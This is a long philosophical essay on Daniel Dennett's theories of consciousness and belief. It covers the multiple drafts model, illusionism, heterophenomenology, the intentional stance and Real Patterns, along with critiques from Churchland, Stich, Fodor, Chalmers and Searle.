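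Dennett and Kinsbourne compared the brain to the British Empire in 1815, when troops fought the Battle of New Orleans fifteen days after negotiators in Belgium had signed a peace treaty. If news of the battle reached the commander in Calcutta on day 35 and news of the treaty on day 40, he could still tell that the treaty came first because the letters were dated. Similarly, one part of the brain can register that A came before B even if it receives the news of B first. The comparison also suggests why there may be no exact moment at which a person becomes conscious of something, since officials across the Empire learned of the peace on different days and none of those days was the day the Empire as a whole learned of it.

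### Multiple drafts

Dennett and Kinsbourne proposed the multiple drafts model in place of the Cartesian theatre. Different parts of the brain work out different features of a scene at different times. For example, one part may detect that something has appeared before others detect its shape and, later, its colour. Once one part has detected the colour, no other part has to detect it again or display it to an inner audience. Many of these results disappear without a trace, while others affect what the person says, remembers, feels or does next.

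The brain goes on revising all this material for hundreds of milliseconds, so a researcher who asks someone what she is experiencing will get different accounts depending on when he asks. By the next day she may have no account left, or only a tidied-up one. Asking too early disrupts the process he wants to learn about. Dennett and Kinsbourne denied that any of these drafts is the final record of what she was really conscious of. They used the model to explain timing illusions such as colour phi, in which an experimenter flashes two still spots of different colours and people report a single moving spot that changes colour partway.

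Dennett gave a more everyday example in *Explaining the "Magic" of Consciousness* (2003). Across a room in a North Carolina museum he saw Bellotto's view of Dresden, with a crowd crossing a bridge, and he walked over to enjoy the costumes and carriages. Up close he found only blobs of paint. He thought it almost certain that his brain had formed an expectation of hats and coats without producing an inner image of them. He noticed the expectation only when it failed.

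He took the same view of colour. The eye turns light into nerve signals, and Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, argued that nothing deeper in the brain turns those signals back into colours. On this view, patterns of signals represent red without being red, and there is no place for a quality that belongs to the brain's activity itself, beyond what the activity represents.

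Few people now defend a literal theatre, but a critic can accept that conscious experience involves many brain regions and takes time to form, and still think there is a fact about what it contained. In *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, their reply to commentators, Dennett and Kinsbourne wrote that people who openly reject Cartesian materialism are often still drawn to it. That seems a fair charge against anyone who insists on an exact moment of awareness, but it has less force against someone who thinks qualia belong to widespread brain activity without sharp boundaries. To answer that person, Dennett needed to explain what being conscious consists in.

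### Fame in the brain

Dennett (2001), in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, admitted that the multiple drafts model had not given people a vivid enough replacement for the theatre, and he compared consciousness to fame. A television picture needs a screen, but a person can become famous without going anywhere or turning into anything else. Something the brain has registered also becomes conscious where it is, by gaining more influence over the rest of the brain than its competitors. Dennett thought "clout" was a better word than "fame", because fame requires an audience of conscious people and parts of a brain are not conscious.

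He regarded this as a version of the global workspace model, on which information becomes conscious when activity across the brain makes it available for memory, evaluation and action. Some scientists who liked that model thought this wide availability must produce a further effect, the experience itself. Dennett thought this mistakenly brought qualia back, because on his view the availability is the consciousness.

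He explained this with a story about Jim, who has written a remarkable first novel. On Tuesday a magazine has his picture ready for its cover, and Oprah Winfrey has booked him for her show. On Wednesday an earthquake destroys San Francisco, and for a month nobody pays attention to anything else. Jim has everything that normally makes a person famous, but he does not become famous, because fame is the aftermath, which never comes. Dennett thought it equally incoherent to suppose that something could be conscious for a few milliseconds and have none of the usual effects.

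Ned Block, a philosopher who defends qualia, thinks people may have experiences they do not know they are having, because the information never becomes widely available. Dennett asked what would make these experiences. Most people's intuitions probably favour Block in some cases. If a patient feels a stab of pain just as the anaesthetic takes hold, and it leaves no trace, it is natural to say that it still hurt. Dennett would have to say that the pain had some effects while it lasted, or that the patient did not consciously feel it. Jim's story shows that fame depends on its effects, but Block and others deny that experience does.

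### Handsome is as handsome does

Dennett's account of consciousness is a form of functionalism, which he summed up with the proverb "handsome is as handsome does". His general principle was that "matter matters only because of what matter can do." A heart is basically a pump, and anything that pumped blood without damaging it could serve as one. Dennett thought a mind was similarly a control system, which in people happens to consist of neurons. When some neuroscientists took their discoveries about the brain's chemistry as evidence against functionalism, he replied that the chemistry matters because of the jobs the molecules do, which is what a functionalist would expect.

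He used this to pose a dilemma for anyone who believes in qualia. Experiences have more effects than anyone could list. A woman once hit by a yellow car may feel alarm at one shade of yellow, and the smell of a childhood dish may relax someone very slightly. If "qualia" means whatever is missing from the list, then qualia exist, but they are only more effects of the same kind. If it means something separate from every cause and effect of an experience, no functional theory could ever include it, and Dennett saw no reason to believe in it. Returning to his comparison with money, he joked that some Americans think francs and yen are worth what they will buy, while dollars also have a value of their own. Economics is not at fault for never finding that value.

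Dennett's opponents will say that the comparison with a dollar fails, because they are directly aware of the redness of red and nobody is aware of an inner value in a dollar. But the dilemma shows that pointing to subtle effects of experience does not support qualia, because a functionalist can accept all of those effects.

In 2018 Dennett tried to say more about what there is "instead of qualia", using the typesetting program TeX as his model. Donald Knuth, who wrote TeX, put virtual glue between the words on a line so that the program could stretch the gaps to fit the line to the margins. The glue is elastic because Knuth wrote rules that make it behave that way, and it has no smell or shine because he had no use for them. Block had argued for "mental paint", properties of an experience distinct from the properties it represents things as having. Dennett suggested that the paint might be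 virtual too. The brain would represent red in a form that its other systems can readily use, and this representation would do everything that people think the quale of red does, without any redness in the brain.

Dennett added that a representation is useless unless something can use it, so theorists who appeal to representations must eventually explain how they are used. He had not yet done so himself. He conceded that the brain is built very differently from a computer and that he had only "a very promising hunch to follow up on".

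### Taking people at their word, up to a point

A functionalist account has to cover everything that conscious people do, including what they say about their own experience. Dennett called his method of collecting this evidence heterophenomenology, the study of experience as it seems to somebody else. A researcher records what a subject says, along with other signs such as button presses, and interprets them as sincere statements about what she is experiencing. The researcher uses these statements to describe the world as the subject takes it to be, without judging whether she is right, much as someone can summarize a novel without claiming that its events happened. The researcher then looks for what causes the subject to believe and say these things.

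For example, a woman stares at an American flag printed in the wrong colours, looks away at a white screen and says that she sees red stripes, which are an after-image. The researcher records red stripes as part of her world. According to a review of one of Dennett's books in the journal Inference, his view is that there are no red stripes on the screen, on her retina or in her brain. The researcher has to explain why it seems to her that there are. Dennett compared this to anthropologists studying a tribe that believes in a forest god. They can describe the god in detail, as the tribe conceives him, and leave open what lies behind the belief.

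Dennett (2003) called the method the soundest way to take the first-person point of view seriously. He also thought it was nothing new, and pointed out that every experiment in the journal issue he discussed in 2001 had followed it, whatever the experimenters thought about qualia. People can be authorities on how things seem to them, but they have no special insight into what makes things seem that way. For example, almost anyone can say at once that they have never eaten a live frog, but they can only guess how they arrived at the answer.

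Critics doubted that heterophenomenology is neutral. In *Killing The Straw Man*, the philosopher Dan Zahavi quotes Dennett's remark that "the reports are the data, they are not reports of data", and infers that heterophenomenologists study what people say about conscious phenomena rather than the phenomena. The psychologist Max Velmans defended an alternative in an email exchange with Dennett, *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology* (2001), arguing that researchers should treat reports as fallible descriptions of real experiences. Chalmers argued that no description of brain processes and behaviour captures what people know first-hand. Dennett replied that he too went beyond brains and behaviour, to what people believe about their experience.

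That answer is correct, but Chalmers thinks the experiences themselves are data, as well as the beliefs about them. The method alone does not settle this, because a dualist could run the same experiments and write up the same reports. Dennett's conclusion that there are no qualia depends on the last step, when the researcher explains the reports and finds that qualia are not among their causes.

### Illusionism

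The philosopher Keith Frankish named this position illusionism in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016). He defined it as the view that experiences do not really have phenomenal properties, or felt qualities, and that the task is to explain why they seem to. He compared the main approaches to consciousness to the ways a scientist might respond to someone who appears to move objects by thought. The scientist could accept the power and revise physics, accept it and look for a known force that explains it, or conclude that it is a trick and work out how the performer does it. Dualists respond to consciousness in the first way, most materialists in the second and illusionists in the third.

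Many materialists say that felt qualities are real but are not private, ineffable or intrinsic, though people tend to suppose they are. Frankish called this view weak illusionism and argued that it is unstable. Illusionists who deny that felt qualities exist already accept that experiences have physical properties which introspection misrepresents as felt qualities. To hold a different view, weak illusionists must say what more there is to a felt quality that is not private, ineffable or intrinsic, and Frankish doubted that anyone could.

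He also argued that if someone can fully explain why people believe in UFOs without mentioning any UFOs, the belief is poor evidence that UFOs exist. Many dualists accept that physical processes fully explain why people say they have experiences with special qualities. If so, these reports are poor evidence for the qualities. Chalmers acknowledges the force of this argument but doesn't accept its conclusion.

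Dennett's "Illusionism as the Obvious Default Theory of Consciousness" (2016), a commentary on Frankish's article, argues that researchers should start with illusionism, develop it in detail and abandon it only if it fails. Dennett draws a parallel with stage magic, where someone who sees a magician saw a woman in half looks for the trick before proposing a new theory of anatomy. Frankish's reply, "Not Disillusioned", places Dennett among the advocates of illusionism.

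Dennett had compared consciousness to stage magic for years. The writer Lee Siegel found that when he told people he was writing about magic, they asked whether he meant real magic. By this they meant miracles, which do not happen, rather than conjuring, which does. Dennett thought many people reason similarly about consciousness and assume that anything a brain could do with ordinary machinery cannot be the real thing. In a 2012 interview with Big Think he said that consciousness "is wonderful, but it is not a miracle". He accepted that people see colours, suffer pain and enjoy their dinners, and that these states differ from one another in ways that matter to the people who have them. He denied that the states also have a quality, beyond everything they do, which people discover by looking inward.

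A small fault in the brain could produce déjà vu, which some people take as a memory of a past life. Dennett, developing a suggestion by the psychologist Pierre Janet, imagined that visual signals travel to a familiarity detector by two routes, one a few milliseconds slower than the other. The slower signal would match the trace that the faster one had just left, and the detector would register the scene as familiar. A faulty detector could produce the same impression with only one route. The person could not tell which had happened, because both would feel the same.

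He also compared consciousness to the screen of a computer. Someone who drags a document into a folder controls the machine very well, though nothing inside it is shaped like a folder. In Dennett's view, people's ideas of their own experiences are similarly simple stand-ins for complicated events in the brain. Frankish notes that Dennett also stressed that the brain, unlike a computer, has no user in front of the screen. The illusion consists in what people judge and feel inclined to say about their inner lives, and it arises because the brain's systems have only limited access to one another.

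Frankish and Dennett differ somewhat over how deep the illusion goes. Frankish thinks it resembles an optical illusion, which persists even when people know the truth, and that evolution may have built it in. In 2018 Dennett called qualia a "theorist's illusion", a product of bad theory rather than observation. On this account, someone who had never met the theory might not have the illusion. That would make the illusion easier to explain, but it fits badly with how readily people with no philosophical training agree that there is something indescribable about the taste of coffee.

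### Did he explain consciousness away?

Reviewers often accused Dennett of denying the obvious. *Is Consciousness Real?*, a Scientific American blog post on his 2017 book, described him as trying once again to "explain away consciousness". The journalist Robert Wright wrote that the more Dennett explained himself, the more he seemed to mean "that consciousness doesn't exist". Dennett complained that people reduced his theory to the claim that consciousness is an illusion, asked whose illusion it was, and stopped there. The most common objection to his view is that an illusion of experience must itself be an experience.

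Dennett held that a good theory of consciousness should make the mind look like an abandoned factory, full of humming machinery with nobody there to watch it. A theory that still includes an inner observer leaves that observer's consciousness unexplained. He urged theorists to keep asking what he called the hard question: once something has become conscious, what happens next? In his view, researchers who have traced all the remembering, enjoying, fearing and reporting that follow will also have explained the subject, because a subject is what does those things.

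Dennett was right that an explanation of consciousness cannot rely on a conscious part, but a theory without one may still fail. A description of machinery could leave out the conscious subject because it has explained the subject or because it has failed to, and the two cases may look alike. Dennett thought we could tell them apart by asking whether the machinery left any of the subject's jobs undone. Chalmers thinks the machinery could do every job and the hard problem would remain.

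Frankish considered whether illusionists must say that people are zombies. He answered that they must if zombies lack only phenomenal properties. But zombies are supposed to have no inner life, and illusionists deny that this is true of anyone with our powers of introspection. He also thought people could keep talking about how experiences feel, just as a playgoer can find Lear's anguish heart-breaking without making a mistake, although nobody on the stage is in anguish.

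Dennett accepted the label of eliminative materialism in 1988. *Dennett's Illusionism*, a summary from the science and philosophy television series Closer To Truth, calls his theory illusionist or even eliminativist because he denied that there are qualia as philosophers traditionally conceive them. He was an eliminativist about qualia but a functionalist about consciousness, which he thought was real, though different from how it seems. A critic who thinks that consciousness consists of qualia will see these two positions as contradictory.

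### Illusionism after Dennett

Frankish has continued to defend illusionism since Dennett's death in April 2024. Some people find the view morally objectionable because they think illusionists deny consciousness itself. Frankish (2024) replies in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* that illusionists deny only the properties that philosophers have traditionally thought make an experience conscious.

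*Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers* (2024) restates Dennett's argument against inner observers. If a person has to perceive her qualia, it seems she must also perceive that perceiving, and so on without end. This works against the view that qualia are objects on an inner screen. But philosophers who think that having a quale is already a way of being aware of it can stop the regress at the first step.

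*Illusionism Big and Small*, which appeared in October 2024 with a dedication to Dennett, makes a larger revision. It treats illusionism as a framework that can include many theories of consciousness, and describes six. One is the attention schema theory, on which the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, and people claim to have a mysterious inner awareness because the model depicts attention that way. The theory describes some of the mechanism that Dennett promised but did not supply. But the paper defines illusionism only as the view that consciousness is not exactly what people think it is. That definition would include Frankish's weak illusionists, so a scientist could accept it and still believe in qualia, which Dennett did not.

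## Beliefs and desires: why Dennett did not eliminate them

Dennett rejected qualia partly because he thought nothing in the brain could correspond to them. Other materialists were making a similar case against beliefs and desires. Dennett shared many of their views about the brain but did not reject beliefs.

### Churchland's case against folk psychology

Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, wrote that sensations had been the main obstacle for materialists twenty years earlier, and that propositional attitudes had since taken their place. His argument for giving up the attitudes runs roughly as follows:

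1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, so it could turn out to be false.
2. It leaves a great deal of mental life unexplained.
3. It has made almost no progress in twenty-five centuries.
4. It does not fit the sciences that are coming to explain human behaviour.
5. A theory with this record is probably false, so a mature neuroscience will probably replace it, and there will turn out to be no beliefs or desires.

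To show that folk psychology is a theory, Churchland compared its generalisations with the laws of physics. A body of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f/m*. Similarly, a person who believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, will believe that *q*, barring confusion or distraction. The physical law depends on arithmetical relations between numbers, and the psychological one on logical relations between propositions. If Churchland is right that folk psychology is a theory, introspection cannot show that beliefs exist, because someone who feels certain that she has beliefs is describing her inner states in terms of a theory she learned as a child. Churchland compared this certainty to that of people who thought they could see the heavens turning round them every day.

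His list of things that folk psychology leaves unexplained includes mental illness, differences in intelligence, the speed of memory, the ability to catch a ball on the run, and why people spend a third of their lives asleep. He thought learning was an especially hard case, because if it consists in storing and handling propositional attitudes, it is difficult to see how a baby learns to handle them in the first place.

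Paul Churchland also thought the history of folk psychology counted against it. People once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, but they gradually stopped applying folk psychology to anything except people and the higher animals. Even there, he thought, we explain one another's behaviour hardly any better than Sophocles did. Meanwhile, physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience have grown into one connected account of what human beings are, and he saw no place in it for beliefs. He compared folk psychology to alchemy at the time modern chemistry was taking shape.

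The gaps seem to be the weakest part of the case for elimination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Terence Horgan and James Woodward reply that a theory can fail to explain everything without being radically false. Few people expected beliefs and desires to explain sleep. Others have answered the charge of stagnation by pointing to research in scientific psychology that folk psychology inspired. The poor fit with neuroscience is more serious, but *What Price Neurophilosophy?* argues that it would not justify elimination either. Classical genetics has failed to reduce to molecular genetics, and this is no reason to eliminate classical genetics. Churchland also needs the claim that the brain contains nothing even roughly like a belief, and in 1981 he could only predict this.

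### Stich and the neural networks

In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science: The Case Against Belief* (1983), Stephen Stich objected to the way people sort beliefs by what they are about. He argued that this is too vague for a science, ignores differences that affect behaviour, and breaks down for the mentally ill and the very young. For example, if a toddler says that Grandma lives in the telephone, there may be no good way to say what he believes. Stich wanted psychologists to classify mental states by their form, much as a computer handles symbols by their shape and not their meaning. But this is a proposal about scientific categories, like Griffiths's about emotion, and does not imply that nobody has beliefs.

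Seven years later, Stich co-wrote an argument with a more radical conclusion. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, began with an assumption they found in ordinary thinking, which they called propositional modularity. It holds that each belief is a separate state with its own meaning, and that it can cause something on one occasion and have no effect on another. Suppose Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel has closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. Common sense allows that he used only his belief about the hotel, only his belief about the train, or both, and that there is usually a fact about which of these happened.

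They then built a small neural network, a program in which simple units pass numbers to one another along connections of varying strength. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. They coded ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs", as strings of ones and zeros. They then adjusted the connections until the output was above 0.9 for the true sentences and below 0.1 for the false ones. The network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, neither of which was in its training data.

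This network stores the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it stores that information alone, because every answer depends on many connections that also contribute to other answers. So it makes no sense to ask whether the stored sentence about dogs played a part when the network answered a question about cats. Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", and its connection strengths differed throughout from those of the first. Both networks could represent someone who believes that dogs have fur, but they shared no feature that a theory of such networks could identify as that belief. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like this, it contains nothing that could be a belief.

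Ramsey and colleagues' argument is conditional, and they did not claim that human memory works like this. Dennett was among those who doubted that such networks could grow from sixteen sentences to many thousands. Large language models have since removed that doubt about networks in general, but whether brains store information the same way is still an open question.

Other critics looked for beliefs inside the network. One suggestion was that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network receives that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues answered that such patterns last only as long as the input does, whereas people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. A disposition to produce the pattern would last, but they thought a network's dispositions are too entangled for one to be active while another is inactive,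 as can happen with Clouseau's beliefs.

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a test for whether a belief caused something, and it does not require beliefs to be separate parts. If someone sees a car crash and dials 999, the belief that there has been a crash caused the call, because without it there would have been no call, while the caller's belief that cats have fur made no difference. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), replied that the test fails for Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau reasoned only from the train. Had he not known about it, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so Clark's test would wrongly imply that his belief about the train did nothing. That seems a good objection to the test, but it leaves open whether a creature must have separately active states to have beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* denies that the network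 argument shows that beliefs do not exist. The comparison is again with tables, which exist even though quantum physics contains nothing that matches the ordinary idea of one.

### Stich changes his mind

By 1991 Stich had come to think that arguments for eliminativism, including his own, left out a step. They concluded that there are no beliefs because folk psychology is wrong about beliefs in many ways. That inference needs a theory of reference, an account of how words attach to things. If a word refers only to what fits nearly everything people say about it, a few mistakes are enough to eliminate almost anything. But if a word can refer to whatever its use historically traces back to, however wrong people have been about it, it is hard to see how anything could be eliminated, and even phlogiston might turn out to be oxygen.

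In the 1990 paper he and his co-authors had assumed that the right theory lay somewhere between these extremes. He now doubted that there was a right theory for such cases. Philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions, and when people imagine that a theory is badly wrong, they often have no clear intuition about whether its terms still refer to anything. So if folk psychology is as wrong as eliminativists think, the claim that there are no beliefs is probably neither true nor false. He added that even if people did have clear intuitions, these would only show which of many possible ways of connecting words to the world they happen to favour, and he could not see why anyone should care.

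Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Stich and His Critics* notes that Stich's later models of the mind freely include "belief-boxes" and "desire-boxes". His objection also leaves those who believe in beliefs without a determinate truth to defend. It doesn't affect Churchland's forecast that scientists will stop using the concept, because that could happen whatever the word "belief" refers to.

### Self-refutation and success

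Lynne Rudder Baker's *Saving Belief* (1987) helped revive C. D. Broad's complaint that eliminativists refute themselves. In the newer form, asserting something requires believing it, so an eliminativist who asserts that there are no beliefs has at least one. In another version, a sentence is just noise unless it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate, so eliminativism can be meaningful only if it is false.

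Paul Churchland replied with a story from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people thought living things differed from dead ones by containing vital spirit. In the story, someone denies that this spirit exists, and a critic answers that if this were true, the speaker would be dead and his words would be meaningless noise. The critic is assuming the theory in dispute, and Paul Churchland thought that people who say assertion requires belief do the same.

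The reply works up to a point. The sentence "there are no beliefs" is not contradictory, and an eliminativist can say that assertion will turn out to depend on some other state. But chemists eventually explained what living things have instead of vital spirit, and eliminativists have not explained what people express instead of beliefs. Paul Boghossian raised a related objection, arguing that the reasons for denying that mental states have content apply equally to sentences. This leaves the eliminativist saying both that nothing has truth conditions and that claims about content are false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey answered that an eliminativist could reject the account of meaning behind this objection. They accepted that finding another account would be hard, and thought this made eliminativism implausible but not incoherent.

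Jerry Fodor, the leading defender of beliefs as real states inside the head, argued in 1987 that the best explanation of folk psychology's success is that it is roughly true and people really have beliefs and desires. If two people agree by letter to meet at a railway station in a month's time, we can predict that both will be there and usually be right. No neuroscientist could predict this by studying their brains. Eliminativists reply that people often overestimate a familiar theory's success, as believers in vital spirit and phlogiston did, because they overlook its failures until they have a better theory.

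The reply is weaker here than it would be for phlogiston, because Churchland had called folk psychology "a marvelous intellectual achievement" in 1979. He agreed that it predicts what people do, but he disagreed with Fodor about what has to be true of people for the predictions to work. Dennett's answer differed from both of theirs.

### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one works out its behaviour from its physical state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which is how people can use an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, asks what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. *Dennett’s Response to Eliminativism*, a set of lecture notes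 from the University of Hong Kong, gives the example of trapping a raccoon. The trapper assumes that the raccoon is rational and tries to outwit it, without needing any opinion about what goes on in its brain.

On this view, a creature has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour from the intentional stance, whatever mechanism produces that behaviour. Stich saw that anyone who accepted this view could ignore the network argument, because no discovery about memory could show that such a creature had no beliefs.

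Dennett used the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented, to illustrate how recognising patterns can make prediction easier. The game takes place on a grid of squares, each on or off. At each step, a square with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a square with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other square turns off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole future of the grid. But certain groups of five "on" squares, known as gliders, move diagonally across it, and a person who knows about gliders can often predict what will happen without working through every square.

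In principle, someone could build a computer out of such shapes and program it to play chess. By one estimate, a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take up about ten trillion squares. An observer could apply the rule to all of them for hundreds of thousands of steps, or realise that the machine is playing chess and look for White's best move. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, thought people avoid about as much calculation when they predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him. Nobody could make that prediction by tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals from his eyes to his muscles.

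### How a noisy pattern can be real

Dennett still had to say whether beliefs exist or are only a useful way of talking. He compared them to centres of gravity, which physicists take seriously even though they are not physical parts of anything. He also described "Dennett's lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock he had ever lost. This point is just as well defined but has no use. He used patterns to explain why some abstract things deserve to count as real.

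Dennett printed six frames, A to F, each a grid of ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made them all by alternating ten black dots and ten white dots along each row, which gives five black bars, a pattern he called bar code. It also added random noise, in a different proportion for most of the frames. At 1 per cent noise the bars are almost perfect, and at 50 per cent nobody can see them.

Sending a frame by stating the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, one per dot. A sender who has noticed the bars can instead state the rule for them and list the exceptions. Frame D has about nine wrong dots. Ten bits can identify any one of 900 dots, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the list takes about 90 bits. Even with a few dozen more for the rule, the message is far shorter than 900 bits, and the receiver can rebuild the frame exactly.

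With more noise, this simple list becomes too long. Ninety exceptions at ten bits each already take 900 bits. But a more efficient code can do better. If noise reverses a proportion *p* of the dots at random, the exceptions need on average about 900 × H(*p*) bits, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). Applied to Dennett's frames, the formula gives these figures:

| Frame | Noise | Wrong dots (about) | Bits for the exceptions (about) |
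|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 |

In frame E a third of the dots are wrong, but 77 bits are still left over, enough to state the rule briefly. In frame F no bits are left over, so mentioning the bars only makes the message longer. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has found that description. By this test the bars are real in frames A to E but not in F, even though the same program produced all six frames.

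On this account, folk psychology is a short description of something extremely complicated. Someone who predicts what Maria will do from her belief that it will rain will sometimes be wrong, but will do far better than chance with very little effort. Dennett argued that a person who bets on a simple, noisy pattern and allows for the errors can get just as rich as one who works hard to follow a more accurate pattern.

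Suppose that Brown and Jones each have a reliable way of interpreting a woman called Ella. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, Jones predicts that she won't, and she does. Jones can treat this as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted that she would order steak. Dennett accepted the odd consequence that, if their records are equally good in the long run, nothing deeper determines which of them described her real beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson, whose view was otherwise close to Dennett's, thought rival interpretations were more like Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for the same facts. Many readers will feel that Ella either intended to kill herself or did not. Dennett agreed that in her last moments the evidence would favour Brown, but he thought that anyone who looked at her that closely had stopped using the intentional stance.

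### Too generous for Churchland, too weak for Fodor

Churchland had attacked this kind of defence ten years before "Real Patterns". He imagined an alchemist who holds that metals are shiny and melt because they contain a spirit called mercury. When chemists find no spirits, the alchemist says that "being ensouled by mercury" is a functional state, which any substance is in if it shines, melts when heated and combines with other substances in the right ways. No chemical discovery could then refute him. Churchland thought that functionalists, including Dennett, were protecting beliefs in the same way, and that this defence was too permissive because it could also rescue alchemy or phlogiston.

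Dennett had also argued that folk psychology sets a standard of rational thought, and that no description of neurons could replace that standard. Churchland replied that the laws of gases depend on arithmetic, yet nobody thinks those laws prescribe how gases should behave. He said that we happen to value most of the patterns of thought that folk psychology describes, but may come to value others once we understand thinking better.

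The bar-code test excludes astrology. As Dennett remarked, nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see, only by selling them. Alchemy is harder to exclude. Things that shine and melt do tend to share other properties, so the alchemists had found some sort of pattern, and the test seems to count it as real. Dennett could reply that chemistry describes the same facts better, and that people find the improvement worth the added complexity. He doubted that neuroscience would ever do this for belief. A full account of someone's neurons would predict more than folk psychology does, but it might be hardly shorter than a dot-by-dot list, and nobody could use it in conversation. Dennett said Churchland was "playing a hunch" about a future theory, and offered to discuss odds with anyone who wanted to bet on it.

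Dennett and Churchland disagreed less about the brain. Churchland had suggested that the real states of the brain might be like solid shapes in four or five dimensions, and that a spoken sentence is a one-dimensional projection of such a shape, much as a shadow is a projection of an object. Dennett liked this idea. Both thought beliefs look as definite as sentences because people report them in words. Churchland concluded that there may be no beliefs behind the reports, while Dennett concluded that the reports are a rough but real measurement of something.

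Fodor thought beliefs had to be more than this. On his theory, a belief is a sentence written in the brain's own code, the language of thought, and folk psychology works because it tracks those sentences despite distraction and error. If beliefs were only patterns in behaviour, with no matching structure in the brain, the success of folk psychology would be unexplained. Dennett called this view "industrial-strength Realism" and replied with more frames. He scattered black dots thickly around five positions and thinly between them. Then he repeatedly placed a small window on the frame at random and gave every dot inside it the majority colour. Fairly sharp bars appeared, though the program contained no instruction to draw bars. In the same way, evolution and learning can make people's behaviour roughly rational without writing rules in their heads, just as birds' wings follow the principles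 of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

Dennett denied that this left beliefs without effects. A "Free Lunch" sign outside a restaurant will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what passers-by will come to believe predicts the difference far better than the colour of the lettering does. He counted anything that makes this sort of testable difference as a cause. Fodor could still raise the case of Clouseau, who seems to have reasoned either from the train or from the hotel. If neither interpretation predicts better than the other, Dennett has to say that there may be no fact about which one Clouseau reasoned from. That seems a real drawback, though a smaller one than giving up beliefs.

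### Does "eliminative materialist" fit Dennett?

The label "eliminative materialism" fits Dennett's view of qualia, as he defined them, but not his view of beliefs. He accepted the label for qualia in 1988, though Closer To Truth reports that he resisted being called an eliminativist. He opened "Real Patterns" by complaining that philosophers recognise only two positions on beliefs, realism and eliminative materialism, and he wanted a milder realism between them. He ended the paper by declining to say whether his view was a kind of realism or of instrumentalism, the view that beliefs are only useful fictions, because he thought his own view was clearer than either label. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey has separate questions about consciousness and propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires.

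A critic may still suspect that Dennett applied two standards. He concluded that there were no qualia when nobody could tell whether the taste of Chase's coffee had changed, but when nothing could settle what Ella believed, he concluded that beliefs are real but sometimes indeterminate. If he had defined beliefs as strictly as qualia, for instance as Fodor's sentences in the brain, he would have had to deny that they exist. He could also have kept qualia by defining them as loosely as beliefs, as whatever states lead people to talk about tastes and colours.

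Dennett kept beliefs but rejected qualia because he thought the word "belief" has a use that doesn't depend on any theory of what beliefs are made of. In his view, people who stopped talking about beliefs could no longer make sense of one another, but they could drop qualia and still describe everything that tasting coffee leads a person to do and say. Philosophers who disagree usually answer that predicting behaviour was never the reason for believing in qualia.

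## Critics who say experience cannot be denied

Many philosophers think Dennett's arguments against qualia must contain a mistake, because they find the conclusion plainly false. In their view, a person in pain feels the pain rather than positing it to explain her behaviour, and she can be surer of it than of any premise in an argument against it. These critics disagree about what consciousness is. John Searle thought it was a biological product of the brain, Galen Strawson is a materialist, Thomas Nagel thinks science may have to admit non-physical factors, and David Chalmers argues that materialism is false.

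### Searle's pinch

In *The Mystery of Consciousness* (1995), a review of several books including *Consciousness Explained*, Searle asked readers to pinch their left forearms. The pinch produces a small pain with a certain feel, and he thought a theory of consciousness had to explain such feelings. Unlike mountains and molecules, they exist only when someone experiences them. He accused Dennett of denying that such feelings exist while keeping the word "consciousness" for things that outsiders can observe.

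Dennett answered in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in December 1995 with Searle's response. He wrote that consciousness would remain a mystery until someone found an obvious intuition about it and showed that it was false. He suggested that the false intuition was people's conviction that they know what they are talking about when they speak of pain as a feeling that an injury causes and that then causes their reactions.

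Searle replied that the dispute was not about intuitions. He agreed that people have some false ones about consciousness. For example, a pain in the arm seems to be located in the arm, and he thought neurobiologists had shown that it isn't. But an intuition can be false only where how things seem can differ from how they are. He thought they could not differ when the question is whether conscious states exist, because "the existence of the appearance is the reality in question".

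Searle said that if it consciously seems to him that he is conscious, then he is. Dennett could accept that sentence, because the word "consciously" already assumes what Searle wants to prove. In a 1997 version, which Frankish quotes, Searle left the word out and said that if it seems to him exactly as if he is having conscious experiences, he is having them. Dennett has to reject that claim, and whether he can depends on what it is for something to seem true.

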